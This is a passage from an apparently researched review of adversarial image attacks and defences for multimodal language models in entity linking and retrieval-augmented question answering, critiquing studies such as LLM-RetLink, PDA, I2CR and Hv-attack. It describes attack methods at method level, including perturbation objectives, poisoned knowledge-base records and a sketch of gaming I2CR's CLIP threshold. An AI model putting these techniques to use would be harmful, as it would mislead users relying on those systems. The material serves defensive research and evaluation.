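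*I2CR* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) reports text-only results for entity linking, though not for the benchmark's models. Llama3-8B, fine-tuned on WikiDiverse, chose the right entity 88.6% of the time on that dataset from text alone. GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, scored 68% on a sample of 100. The benchmark's MLLMs scored 67.5% to 69.4% with text and perturbed pictures. The comparison is loose because the studies used different candidates and possibly different text, but the benchmark's models might have done as well or better without pictures. M3EL includes text-to-text linking among its nine tasks, but Wang, Yin and colleagues don't report results for each task.

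Tests of newer models on harder questions still need this text-only control. *MMGist* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on questions from existing benchmarks without the pictures. Text-only accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, which asks about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge.

Another solution is to test attacks only on questions that need the picture. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* introduced the MMStar benchmark, which excludes questions that more than two of eight language models could answer without seeing the picture. Human reviewers chose 1,500 of the remaining questions, and language models scored close to chance on them. If a model stayed accurate under attack on such questions, little of that accuracy could come from the text.

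A model may be harmed even if its answer stays the same. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared the probabilities that 13 models assigned to each option before and after ordinary image corruption, and found that a model may keep its answer but assign it a lower probability.

### Asking the question in several ways

A system can also use text defensively without any extra information about the picture. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite the user's question in five ways and split each version into three simpler questions about visible facts, such as an object's colour or position. The MLLM answers all 15 questions with the picture as input. The language model then combines each group of three answers into one, and a majority vote over the five results determines the final answer.

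PDA was tested on LLaVA-1.5-7B with a PGD attack through the whole model at a budget of 2/255. On VQA-v2, it raised accuracy under attack from 44.5% to 75.4% and hardly changed accuracy on unaltered pictures. On ImageNet-D, a set of synthetic pictures of objects in unusual settings, it raised accuracy under attack from 24.8% to 57.0% and accuracy on unaltered pictures from 62.5% to 75.8%. Unlike the descriptions in the entity-linking benchmark, PDA clearly reduced the accuracy lost to the attack on both datasets.

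Simpler defences did nearly as well, however. The table gives accuracy under the same attack.

| Defence | ImageNet-D | VQA-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 45% |
| Several sampled answers and a vote | 32% | 49% |
| Written reasoning (LLaVA-CoT) | 53% | 51% |
| JPEG compression | 51% | 68% |
| Random changes to the picture | 55% | 70% |
| PDA | 57% | 75% |
| PDA and random changes | 67% | 80% |

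PDA's 57% on ImageNet-D may also be only slightly better than guessing. The example that Xu and colleagues show has two options, "t shirt" and "jeans", and if all the questions have two, guessing would score 50%. In that case, part of the gain could come from breaking the attacker's control over the answer without recovering much of what the picture shows.

Increasing the budget to 8/255 lowered PDA's accuracy only to 54% on ImageNet-D and 72% on VQA-v2. Xu and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks that average the loss over many rewrites, many ways of splitting the question, or both. These left accuracy at 53% to 55% on ImageNet-D and 70% to 74% on VQA-v2. On VQA-v2, the attack that averaged over both was the weakest of the three, although it should have been the strongest. The attacks therefore probably fell far short of the worst case, and a better adaptive attack might lower accuracy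 much more.

PDA added only two to five points of accuracy against three black-box attacks on an open model. It also raised the accuracy of commercial models on pictures perturbed to attack LLaVA, for example from 81% to 90% for GPT-5 on VQA-v2. But Xu and colleagues give no results for these models on unaltered pictures, so the improvement may have little to do with the attack.

The full method took 15.5 seconds per picture with LLaVA-1.5-13B, compared with 4.5 seconds without a defence. A faster version took 5.5 seconds. It skips the splitting step and rewrites the options instead, for example replacing "jeans" and "t shirt" with "lower body wear" and "upper body wear".

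Xu and colleagues didn't test PDA on entity linking, where it would probably help with some candidates more than others. Questions about colour, shape and material could distinguish the fruit from the company Apple, but would do little to distinguish portraits of James Doohan and William Shatner in uniform.

### Linking from text first

In entity linking, the sentence around a name is often more informative than the photograph, so a system can use the photograph only when necessary. Liu and colleagues' I2CR system first finds ten candidates with similar names, and a fine-tuned language model chooses one from the text alone. A text-embedding model then compares the chosen entity's description with the sentence. If they don't match well enough, the system discards the candidate and chooses again.

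I2CR uses the picture only after this. CLIP scores how well the picture matches the chosen entity's description, and the process ends if the score is above a fixed threshold. Otherwise, a separate model turns the picture into text, and the language model chooses again with that text added to the prompt. I2CR has four of these image-to-text models. One reads any writing in the picture, one captions the whole picture, one captions its parts, and one lists tags. I2CR uses one per round to avoid overloading the language model.

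Liu and colleagues designed I2CR partly to handle misleading pictures. In one of their examples, the text makes clear that "MySpace" is a website, but the photograph shows a person holding a gun. A system that always combines the photograph with the text might link the name to a person or a viral video.

The full I2CR system chose the right entity 92.2% of the time on WikiMEL, 91.6% on WikiDiverse and 86.8% on Richpedia-MEL. Without the two steps that use the picture, accuracy fell to 86.4%, 88.9% and 83.7%. An attack that only made the pictures uninformative would therefore lower accuracy by roughly three to six percentage points. I2CR took 7.66 seconds per mention on average.

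Liu and colleagues tested only unaltered pictures, but a misleading picture could do more harm than a missing one. The system uses CLIP's score to decide whether to look further, and an attacker can download the same version of CLIP. One attack would raise the score for a wrong entity suggested by the text, so that the system accepts it immediately. This would only keep the picture from correcting mistakes the language model had already made.

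A more damaging attack would lower CLIP's score for the right entity, which would trigger the captioning step. If the perturbation also caused errors in the captioning models, false captions would enter the prompt. The perturbation would have to transfer to the Microsoft Azure services that Liu and colleagues used for this step, and the false captions would still have to outweigh the original text. Lowering CLIP's score alone wouldn't be enough, because I2CR falls back on the language model's highest-scoring choice if every round fails.

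### When the text is missing or wrong

A text-first system has no surrounding text to start from when someone uploads a photograph and asks who is in it, as in WIKIPerson and visual entity recognition. A system could still use query decomposition, since the knowledge base describes the candidates, or PDA, which needs only a question. But both can help only if the perturbed image vectors still contain enough information to recognise the entity.

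The more a model relies on text, the less a correct picture helps when the text is wrong. *Words or Vision* (2025) offers a way to measure this by pairing pictures and questions with text that supports the right answer, text that supports a wrong one, or irrelevant text. Without the helpful text, a model could do well by rejecting all text. Running the same three conditions with perturbed pictures would show whether a defence that relies on text also makes a model easier to mislead with a false caption.

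Entity linkers often get text and pictures from the same source, such as a news page or a social media post, so one attacker may control both. Maley and Jadhav's caption attacks on GEMEL showed that the attacker may not need to alter the picture.

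## Retrieval as a defence and as a target

When the input doesn't include a description of an entity, a system can use retrieval augmentation, which means searching an outside source such as Wikipedia and giving the language model the results along with the question. The retrieved text can help against an altered picture if the perturbation doesn't affect the search. But many systems search with the picture itself, so the perturbation can also make them retrieve the wrong text.

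### LLM-RetLink step by step

Wang and colleagues proposed a defence called LLM-RetLink together with their 2025 benchmark. A vision model first describes the picture's contents in a few words, such as "apple" and "fruit". The system then retrieves sentences about the candidate entities from Wikidata and Wikipedia, and a language model uses them to choose the best match.

The published description omits much of what one would need to rebuild the system, including which vision model and language model it uses, their prompts, and how the final step combines the words and the sentences. The six older linkers compare vectors and have no language model to read the retrieved text, and the description doesn't explain how they use it. Presumably their text encoders encode the retrieved sentences instead of the phrase "a photo of" followed by the name.

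Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of an apple so that its embedding moves towards that of a tomato. The candidates are the fruit, the company Apple and the tomato. The vision model labels the altered photograph "tomato" and "vegetable", and the system retrieves a true sentence about each candidate. The language model then compares the sentences with the labels and selects the tomato as the best match. The answer is wrong even though the retrieval and comparison steps worked correctly.

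| Input | Where it comes from | Can the perturbation change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptor words | The vision model, from the picture | Yes |
| Candidate names | The candidate list | No |
| Search query | The descriptor words and the candidates | In part |
| Retrieved sentences | Wikidata and Wikipedia | Which ones, but not what they say |
| Picture in the final step | The user's upload | Yes |
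| Description, in image-plus-text linking | The dataset | No |

The method could still help if the attack succeeds only partly. If the vision model writes "round", "red" and "stem", a sentence about the fruit gives the language model more to match than the name "Apple" alone. Retrieved sentences also help with entities the model doesn't know well, but that benefit is unrelated to attacks and should appear on unaltered pictures too.

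### Higher accuracy and larger losses

Wang and colleagues report that LLM-RetLink makes linking more accurate and more robust. The table compares each MLLM with and without the method in image-only linking under the strong Carlini-Wagner attack. Losses are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Model | Unaltered: without | With | Under attack: without | With | Loss: without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
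| Wikidata-MEL | LLaVA | 61.7% | 74.7% | 37.4% | 44.6% | 24.3 | 30.1 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 63.5% | 78.3% | 27.7% | 56.3% | 35.8 | 22.0 |
| | MiniGPT-4 | 75.0% | 80.5% | 41.5% | 48.4% | 33.5 | 32.1 |
| Richpedia-MEL | LLaVA | 69.0% | 87.1% | 57.8% | 61.6% | 11.2 | 25.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 70.1% | 93.1% | 58.1% | 66.3% | 12.0 | 26.8 |
| | MiniGPT-4 | 74.6% | 95.9% | 58.8% | 69.7% | 15.8 | 26.2 |
| WikiDiverse | LLaVA | 71.7% | 84.5% | 51.6% | 52.4% | 20.1 | 32.1 |
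| | Qwen2.5-VL | 73.8% | 87.1% | 54.2% | 60.9% | 19.6 | 26.2 |
| | MiniGPT-4 | 77.3% | 89.7% | 54.7% | 62.5% | 22.6 | 27.2 |
| M3EL | LLaVA | 40.8% | 55.7% | 22.4% | 32.1% | 18.4 | 23.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 45.9% | 64.4% | 36.6% | 48.2% | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| | MiniGPT-4 | 47.5% | 79.3% | 36.9% | 52.7% | 10.6 | 26.6 |

The method raised accuracy under this attack in all 12 cases, by an average of 9.8 points. But it raised accuracy on unaltered pictures more, by an average of 16.6 points. The loss to the attack therefore grew from an average of 19.4 points to 26.2, and it grew in 10 of the 12 cases. As a share of the accuracy on unaltered pictures, the average loss rose from about 31% to 33%.

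LLM-RetLink improves accuracy under attack, which may reasonably be all that someone running a linking service cares about. But any change that makes a linker better in general is likely to do the same. If LLM-RetLink protected the models from the perturbation, the gap in accuracy between unaltered and altered pictures should have narrowed, and it mostly widened.

The two exceptions are both on Wikidata-MEL, where Qwen2.5-VL's loss fell by 13.8 points and MiniGPT-4's by 1.4. Under the normal Carlini-Wagner attack on the same dataset, MiniGPT-4 did slightly worse with the method (52.3%) than without it (54.4%). These comparisons are also the least reliable, because the undefended image-only results for Wikidata-MEL and WIKIPerson are almost identical, while the results with LLM-RetLink differ. If the undefended figures really come from WIKIPerson, the method's effect on Wikidata-MEL is unknown,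 and the figures should be compared with the WIKIPerson results instead. On WIKIPerson, the method reduced the loss for all three models, from 35.8 to 24.1 points for Qwen2.5-VL, from 24.3 to 20.2 for LLaVA and from 33.5 to 27.3 for MiniGPT-4.

The method did better when the models also had a description of the entity. On the four datasets in the table, it raised average accuracy by 11.6 points both on unaltered pictures and under the strong Carlini-Wagner attack, so the attack still lowered accuracy by an average of 21.9 points. The best evidence that the method can protect a model comes from WIKIPerson, where the image-plus-text results are not duplicated and the average loss fell from 32.5 to 16.5 points.

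However, the retrieved sentences may help there by matching the description instead of the picture. If the description comes from the entity's own knowledge base entry, a search for the right candidate could return nearly the same text, and the model could then match the two texts and ignore the picture. A run with the description and the retrieved sentences but no picture would settle this, but Wang and colleagues don't report one.

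In image-only linking, the six older linkers show much the same pattern as the MLLMs. Averaged over all five datasets, LLM-RetLink raised their accuracy by 20.1 points on unaltered pictures and by 16.5 points under the strong Carlini-Wagner attack. CLIP on WIKIPerson is an extreme case. Its accuracy rose from 33.7% to 82.7% on unaltered pictures but only from 16.7% to 32.9% under attack, so the number of points it lost to the attack nearly tripled. On M3EL, the older linkers still scored only 16% to 18% under this attack with LLM-RetLink, well below the likely score from guessing.

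### Figures from the wrong columns

The abstract gives the improvement from LLM-RetLink as 0.4% to 35.7%. These are the smallest and largest gains for the MLLMs, but the range omits two cases in which accuracy fell. These were MiniGPT-4 under the normal Carlini-Wagner attack and LLaVA on Richpedia-MEL with text under strong PGD, where accuracy dropped from 80.3% to 78.5%. The range also doesn't fit the older linkers. For example, ALIGN on WikiDiverse did worse with the method under five of the six attacks, by as much as 8.3 points.

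Four of the examples in the text also disagree with the results tables:

| Example in the text | Figures in the text | Figures in the results tables |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Richpedia-MEL, strong APGD | 12.7% to 54.8% | 20.0% to 54.8% |
| ALIGN, WIKIPerson with text, normal Carlini-Wagner | 21.6% to 45.9% | 47.9% to 64.3% |
| LLaVA, WIKIPerson with text, normal Carlini-Wagner | 47.4% to 70.3% | 43.4% to 67.6% |
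| Qwen2.5-VL, WikiDiverse, loss under strong attack | 19.6 to 12.2 points | 19.6 to 26.2 points |

In the first three examples, at least one figure comes from the column for a different attack, but the method still helps according to the correct column. The last example matters more because its figure comes from a setting where the method increased the loss. Wang and colleagues cite the 19.6-point loss as evidence that LLM-RetLink reduces the damage from strong attacks, but that figure is for image-only linking under strong Carlini-Wagner.

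The results with the method contain another duplication. SigLIP's six image-only scores under attack are the same for Richpedia-MEL and M3EL, although its scores on the unaltered images differ by ten points between the two datasets.

### No attack on the method itself

Wang and colleagues tested LLM-RetLink on the images from their main benchmark, so the attack was not tailored to the descriptor words, the search or the final comparison. Accuracy could be much lower under an adaptive attack.

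Such an attack can work even though an attacker can't compute gradients through the web search engine, because the descriptor words come straight from the vision model. An attacker with that model's weights can make chosen words more probable, just as the targeted attacks on boxes did with chosen coordinates. If the attack makes the model write "tomato", the unaltered search engine will return results about tomatoes. The attacker may not even need the weights. The transfer attacks of 2026 made commercial models describe the wrong main subject in most attempts, and the vision model in LLM-RetLink only has to name the main subject.

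The experiments also can't separate the effect of searching from the effect of having a description of each candidate. Giving the linker the first sentence of each candidate's Wikipedia article, with no descriptor words or search, might raise accuracy just as much. It would also be safer, because the picture would not affect which sentences the linker reads.

### Attacking the search through the user's picture

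*Hv-attack* targets a question-answering system that does use the picture to search. Its retriever adds the embeddings of the user's picture and question and fetches the five knowledge-base records closest to the sum. A generator, BLIP-2 or LLaVA, then answers from the picture, the question and the records. The attacker changes only the user's picture, by at most 8/255.

To start, the attack looks in the database for the picture least similar to the user's. If the user has photographed a bridge, this might be a picture of a skier. A captioning model describes both pictures. Let z be the embedding of the altered picture plus the embedding of its own caption, and let s be the similarity between two vectors. The first stage searches for a perturbation that lowers the similarity of z to the bridge caption c and raises its similarity to the skier caption c′:

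minimise max( s(z, c) − 0.4 · s(z, c′) + 0.6, 0 )

The printed formula puts the difference between the two similarities inside absolute-value bars. Taken literally, the formula would stop the attack once s(z, c) was 0.4 times s(z, c′). But the text describes an attack that keeps lowering one similarity and raising the other, so the bars may be a misprint.

The second stage starts from that perturbation and adds the user's question. It moves the combined vector away from the text of the question and the original caption, and towards a passage associated with the reference picture, such as an article on winter sports. Each stage takes 50 steps of PGD. The attack is split into stages because the retriever must both recognise what the picture shows and connect the picture and question to a passage that answers the question.

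The table compares the full attack with two simpler attacks. The first is a reimplementation of the attack by Cui and colleagues, which makes a picture match its caption less closely. The second is X-Transfer, a single ready-made perturbation that works on any picture. Recall is the share of questions for which at least one of the five records contains a correct answer.

| Test | Measure | Unaltered | X-Transfer | Cui and colleagues' attack | Full attack |
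|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoSeek, CLIP ViT-H | Recall | 43.26% | 13.49% | 4.86% | 2.31% |
| | BLIP-2, exact match | 20.41% | 5.10% | 13.00% | 3.28% |
| | LLaVA, exact match | 29.77% | 11.91% | 9.48% | 10.45% |
| OK-VQA, CLIP ViT-L/14 | Recall | 50.57% | 48.14% | 12.76% | 14.00% |
| | BLIP-2, VQA score | 38.53% | 32.95% | 32.53% | 28.39% |
| OK-VQA, fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 | Recall | 74.63% | 72.69% | 56.92% | 31.81% |
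| | BLIP-2, VQA score | 41.25% | 35.54% | 33.38% | 28.80% |

The retriever became almost useless on InfoSeek, a test close to entity linking because the retriever has to match the picture to an encyclopedia entry. But the full attack's elaborate design made little difference for LLaVA, which did slightly worse under Cui and colleagues' simpler attack. *Hv-attack* gives the sample as 1,000 questions, but the percentages fit a sample of 823, so the difference between 9.48% and 10.45% is only eight questions.

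The two stages matter much more against the fine-tuned retriever, which was trained to find passages that answer OK-VQA's general-knowledge questions about everyday photographs. The full attack cut its recall by 43 points, compared with 18 for Cui and colleagues' attack. The first stage alone left recall at 54.48% and the second alone at 37.65%, so most of the effect comes from the second stage, which uses the question. Random noise as large as 64/255 hardly affected a fine-tuned retriever, so the loss comes from the computed pattern rather than poorer image quality.

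Fine-tuning probably made the retriever harder to attack because the retriever learned to rely more on the words of the question, which the attacker can't change. But the difference between 31.81% on OK-VQA and 2.31% on InfoSeek also has other causes. Each OK-VQA question has ten accepted answers from different people, many of them common words, and a passage counts as a success if it contains any of them. An irrelevant passage will often do so by accident.

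### Two pictures instead of one

The full attack gives the retriever and the generator different pictures. The retriever gets the photograph with the perturbation from the two stages, and the generator gets the original photograph with X-Transfer's perturbation. In an ordinary system, both receive the one picture the user uploads. An attacker who can only alter that upload would need a single perturbation that works against both within 8/255, and adding the two perturbations together could change a pixel value by as much as 16/255. *Hv-attack* doesn't report results for the full attack with a single shared picture. The two simpler attacks presumably used one, and they still did severe damage on InfoSeek, so the threat doesn't depend on giving the two parts different pictures.

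Comparing the columns gives a rough estimate of how much the retriever and the generator each contribute to the damage. On OK-VQA with the fine-tuned retriever, X-Transfer barely reduced recall but lowered BLIP-2's score by 5.7 points, so most of that loss must have occurred in the generator. The full attack, which uses the same perturbation for the generator but also ruins retrieval, lowered the score by another 6.7 points, so bad retrieval caused about half of the total damage.

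A cleaner test would give the retriever and the generator either the original or the altered picture, in all four combinations. If the system did worse than one without retrieval when only the retriever received the altered picture, the retrieved records would be misleading the generator; otherwise, the generator would be ignoring irrelevant records.

*Hv-attack* has no such baseline without retrieval, so it doesn't show whether the attack made the systems worse than if they had never searched. In *FAIRP*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.6 without retrieval on 1,000 InfoSeek questions. It answered 8.7% correctly when scored by fixed rules and 14.6% when scored by a language model. In *Hv-attack*, the accuracy of a LLaVA model of the same generation fell to 10.45% under the full attack. The samples and scoring differ, but the figures suggest that the attack removed LLaVA's gain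 from retrieval and little more.

LLaVA's score fell much less on OK-VQA, from 63.30% to 54.19%. Many OK-VQA questions need only common knowledge, such as what a pictured animal eats, so a failed search does less harm to a model that can answer them without searching.

### Poisoned knowledge bases

An attacker can add poisoned records to the knowledge base that the system searches, without altering a user's picture. One such record can affect everyone who asks about the same entity. This is a realistic danger for sources that anyone can edit, though none of the studies below tested entity linking.

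Ju and colleagues consider an attacker who can submit only pictures to a knowledge base, where a captioning model writes the accompanying text. The attacker takes pictures unrelated to the user's question and alters them so that their embeddings resemble the combined embedding of the user's picture and question. Another term in the loss keeps each picture's caption the same. The records look harmless because every caption fits what a person sees in the picture, but the retriever ranks them above the useful ones.

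They added three such pictures for each question to a knowledge base of 481,782 records, and the retriever fetched three records at a time. Averaged over three retrievers, four generators and both ways of scoring, accuracy was 17.4% without retrieval, 30.4% with the clean knowledge base and 17.2% with the poisoned one, so the attack cancelled the benefit of retrieval almost exactly. The paper's headline success rate of 77.6% covers only the questions that retrieval had changed from wrong to right.

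Irrelevant records can also make a system less accurate than it would be without retrieval. With UniIR, one of the retrievers, and fixed scoring rules, the poisoned system was right 9.9% of the time, compared with 13.6% without retrieval. The number of poisoned records also matters. In one test that searched by picture alone, a single altered picture always reached the top three but succeeded in only 22.8% of cases, because the generator could usually still find the answer with two other records present. Three altered pictures succeeded in 95.2% of cases.

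The attacker needs the weights of the retriever's image encoder, and pictures made for one retriever reached the top three results of another only 3% of the time. Ju and colleagues penalise visible changes instead of setting a fixed pixel budget, so their results aren't directly comparable with attacks at 8/255.

Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MM-PoisonRAG*, let the attacker write the caption too. For a question about the colour of a dress at a gala, GPT-4 wrote a caption describing a white dress instead of a black one, and an image generator produced a matching picture. With one such image-caption pair per question and no access to the system, the attacker got the intended answer up to 46.4% of the time on MultimodalQA, and up to 56.8% with access to the retriever's weights.

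On WebQA, the other dataset Ha and colleagues used, the black-box attack produced the attacker's answer 15% to 20% of the time but lowered accuracy by at most 5.6 points. The model might have given some of those wrong answers without the attack, but they don't report how often it gave them beforehand.

A second attack in the same study uses one record to disrupt every question. It moves a picture's embedding towards the centre of all the questions' embeddings, so that the retriever scores the picture as relevant to every question. The abstract reports that this drives accuracy to 0%, which happened in one configuration on WebQA, where the attacker had access to the weights of every component. On MultimodalQA, accuracy under the same attack was between 1.6% and 23.2%. The study excluded every question that either of its two models could answer without retrieval, so accuracy without retrieval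 was already close to zero. The experiment therefore can't show whether the poisoned system was worse than one without retrieval.

Attackers can poison pictures without adversarial perturbations. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen et al., 2026) uses an image editor to change the detail that answers a question, such as the number of toes on a rooster, and leaves the rest unchanged. A person who looked closely at the edited picture would give the same wrong answer as the model. The attack works because a captioning model asked for a general description rarely mentions the number of toes, so the caption stays correct and a check on the text finds nothing wrong.

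With 30,000 other pictures in the knowledge base, the edited picture was retrieved and produced the attacker's answer in 40% to 65% of cases, depending on the models. These figures exclude the roughly one quarter of edits that had failed an earlier check. Liang and colleagues also tested questions that the model answered correctly without any picture, and the edited picture changed 62.4% of those answers to the attacker's. The attack is hard to prevent by training a model to rely on what it knows, because trusting a retrieved picture over that knowledge is sensible when the picture is genuine.

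Simple checks offered little protection in any of these studies. A detector of edited images flagged 3.9% of Liang and colleagues' pictures, and a text check blocked 22.8% of their captions. Retrieving three pictures instead of one lowered the attack's success rate only from 70.6% to 63.1%. Ha and colleagues tried a filter that uses CLIP to compare each picture with its caption, and it caught none of their poisoned records. Such a filter is poorly suited to these attacks because both groups made their pictures and captions agree. *Hidden in the Metadata* (2026) instead alters only the metadata stored with a picture.

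### Looking up similar pictures

Retrieval can also defend a model without supplying any text. In *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019) searched a huge database for the 50 pictures most similar to the altered one. They classified those instead of the altered picture and averaged the results, giving more weight to confident predictions. An attacker can perturb the uploaded picture but not its neighbours in the database. The idea is that a perturbation moves a picture away from anything a camera could have produced, and replacing it with real photographs undoes that.

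The classifier was right 76.1% of the time on unaltered ImageNet pictures and 3.8% of the time under an attack that used the classifier's gradients. Using a database of a billion photographs whose hashtags matched ImageNet's classes raised accuracy under the same attack to 46.2%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to 68.1%. With a smaller database, made up of ImageNet's 1.3 million training pictures, accuracy under attack was only 28.6%.

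These attacks did not account for the defence. Dubey and colleagues then designed two that did, and the more direct one changed the features that the system uses to find neighbours. Against an attacker who had those features and the same database, the defence showed what they call "limited robustness". It held up better when the attacker's database was different or much smaller, but it weakened quickly as the two databases shared more pictures. The defence therefore depends on keeping the database secret, which is difficult for a linker that uses a public source like Wikidata.

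The remaining errors would also be a bigger problem for entity linking than for classification. Dubey and colleagues found that the neighbours of an attacked picture usually belonged to a class close to the right one, such as a Labrador instead of a golden retriever. They take this to mean that accuracy figures overstate the attacker's success, because someone who wants an offensive picture to pass as harmless gains nothing from such an error. But entity linking has to distinguish between similar entities, so a near miss is still a failure. For example, retrieving fifty photographs of other men in uniform won't help a system decide whether a portrait shows Doohan or Shatner.

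A system can also search a collection of known attacks. Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Lag, RAG*, built a database of adversarial patches, which are small, conspicuous patterns that an attacker prints or pastes onto part of a scene. Their detector cuts a picture into a grid, finds the stored patches that most resemble each part, and gives them as examples to an MLLM, which judges whether the picture contains a patch. On a test set in which half the pictures had patches, Gemini with four examples was right 91% to 99% of the time, depending on patch size and the classifier the patch was made to fool. Without examples, it was right 53% to 63% of the time, not much better than guessing.

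The detector works only on patches that resemble those in its database, as Kazoom and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker who knew the database could design a patch with an embedding unlike any in it. The attacks on entity linking use imperceptible perturbations that cover the whole picture, leaving no patch to find, so these results provide little evidence about defending against them.

Other methods try to make retrieval more dependable. *Multimodal Adaptive Retrieval Augmented Generation through Internal Representation Learning* (2026) trains a classifier on a model's internal states to decide when to search the web for similar pictures, because a picture that looks similar may show something else. This would avoid some harmful searches, but the internal states depend on the input picture, so an attacker with access to the model's weights could try to fool the classifier as well. *RobustVisRAG*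 (2026) separates a page image's content from its blur or noise during encoding, but it is designed for ordinary damage rather than perturbations computed by an attacker.

### When retrieval adds independent evidence

Suppose the vision model has looked at the altered photograph and written the words w, and a search for those words has returned the documents d. How much should the documents change one's mind about whether the photograph shows an apple or a tomato? By Bayes' rule, the new odds are

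odds(apple : tomato | w, d) = odds(apple : tomato | w) × P(d | apple, w) / P(d | tomato, w)

If the search uses only the words, it returns the same documents for "tomato" whatever the photograph shows. The last fraction is then 1, and the documents add no evidence beyond the words. If the word is wrong, a language model that treats five articles about tomatoes as five confirmations will become more confident in its mistake.

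The documents can still help the linker interpret a correct description. If the vision model writes "man in a red *Star Trek* uniform", an article that describes Doohan's role as the ship's engineer may help the linker match the picture to him. This is probably how LLM-RetLink raised accuracy so much on unaltered pictures. It would also explain why the losses under attack grew, since a linker that relies on correct descriptions for more of its accuracy has more to lose when they are wrong.

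The fraction can differ from 1 only if the search uses something that depends on the real entity and that the perturbation can't affect. The sentence around a name is the obvious choice. A search for "Doohan" and the other words in the caption returns the same articles whether or not someone has altered the portrait. The search could also use a second photograph of the same thing from another source, or the place and time a picture was taken, if the attacker can't edit them.

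Using a different image encoder for the search makes it partly independent of the linker's encoder. The 3% transfer rate between Ju and colleagues' retrievers suggests that an attack on one encoder may not affect a search that uses another, so a linker could treat disagreement between the two as a warning. But Ju and colleagues optimised each picture for a single retriever. Attacks on commercial models transferred far better once attackers used several encoders at once, and the same would probably happen here.

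Fetching a description of every candidate lies in between. The perturbation can't change the descriptions, and they can draw a model's attention to details it would otherwise overlook, such as the number of columns on a court building. But the model still has to check those details in the altered picture. Whether this helps depends on how much of the original detail survives in the image vectors, and no study has measured that for entity linking.

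## Robust encoders and test-time defences

A description of each candidate helps a linker only if the image vectors retain enough of the original picture to compare with it. Some defences try to protect those vectors directly. They either retrain the vision encoder so that small perturbations barely change its output, or leave it unchanged and try to repair each picture or its vector at test time.

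### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make a model's loss small on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small on the worst permitted version of each picture:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

In practice, training alternates between the attacker's inner maximisation and the trainer's outer minimisation. For each batch of images, the training program runs a few steps of PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The attack on the next batch uses the new weights, so the model can't succeed by learning to recognise one fixed set of perturbations. Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training with three steps takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training.

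Adversarial training teaches the model to resist only the kinds of attack that its inner search finds. A weak search leaves the model open to stronger attacks, and training with perturbations of up to 4/255 doesn't guarantee robustness at 16/255. Accuracy on unaltered pictures usually drops as well. In the terms of Ilyas and colleagues, the model learns to stop using non-robust features because the attacker reverses them, even though they help on unaltered pictures.

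### Retraining CLIP's encoder

TeCoA was the first method to apply this idea to CLIP without tying it to one set of classes. It perturbs labelled pictures and trains the image encoder to keep each one close to the text embedding of its class name. FARE needs no labels. It trains the new encoder to give a perturbed picture the same vector that the original CLIP gives the unperturbed one:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ of ‖f_θ(x + δ) − f_CLIP(x)‖₂² ]

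FARE's vectors stay close to CLIP's, so a developer can put FARE's encoder into an existing MLLM without retraining the language model. Like FARE, Sim-CLIP works without labels and keeps its vectors close to CLIP's.

Fu (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, lists results on nine classification datasets under PGD attacks at 1/255. TeCoA raises CLIP's average accuracy under attack from 2.4% to 21.1%, and FARE raises it to 17.8%. On unaltered images, average accuracy falls from 59.6% to 33.9% with TeCoA and to 46.6% with FARE.

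TeCoA and FARE reduce clean accuracy most where classes look alike. On Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, accuracy falls from 85.7% to 71.7% with TeCoA and only to 81.0% with FARE. On a dataset of aircraft models, it falls from 20.1% to 5.3% with TeCoA and to 10.9% with FARE. Telling two aircraft models apart is closer to entity linking than telling a chair from a dolphin, so the averages probably understate how much accuracy a linker would lose.

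### Choosing a robust encoder

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, published in June 2026, drops the requirement to stay close to CLIP. It takes encoders that other groups had already trained adversarially and builds a new LLaVA around each. Training an MLLM is expensive, so the study first uses a cheap test to pick promising encoders. It learns a single linear map W from the robust encoder's vectors to CLIP's, by minimising

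1 − cos( f_CLIP(x), W f_robust(x) )

The mapped vectors can then replace CLIP's image vectors. The test compares them with CLIP's text embeddings of class names and measures accuracy under PGD at 1/255. A high score means the encoder organises images much as CLIP does, even under attack.

Two large encoders, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, did well on this test. Both were trained adversarially on huge numbers of captioned web images and then on ImageNet. Encoders trained adversarially on ImageNet alone did much worse. The ranking held in LLaVA, but only three of the tested encoders were tried there, two strong and one weak, so the comparison checked only whether the test could predict one large gap. The encoders that eventually performed best, AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H, are versions that skip the ImageNet stage, and the reported test results don't include them.

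The table shows how LLaVA-1.5-7B performed with several encoders. Captioning scores are CIDEr averages over two datasets. CIDEr measures how closely a caption's wording matches human-written captions for the same picture, and it can exceed 100. Question-answering accuracies are averages over four datasets. The attack used gradients through the whole model and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. It first ran APGD against several correct answers for each picture, then used higher numerical precision to attack again the pictures that had withstood the first stage.

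| Encoder | Captioning: unaltered | Captioning: attacked | Questions: unaltered | Questions: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

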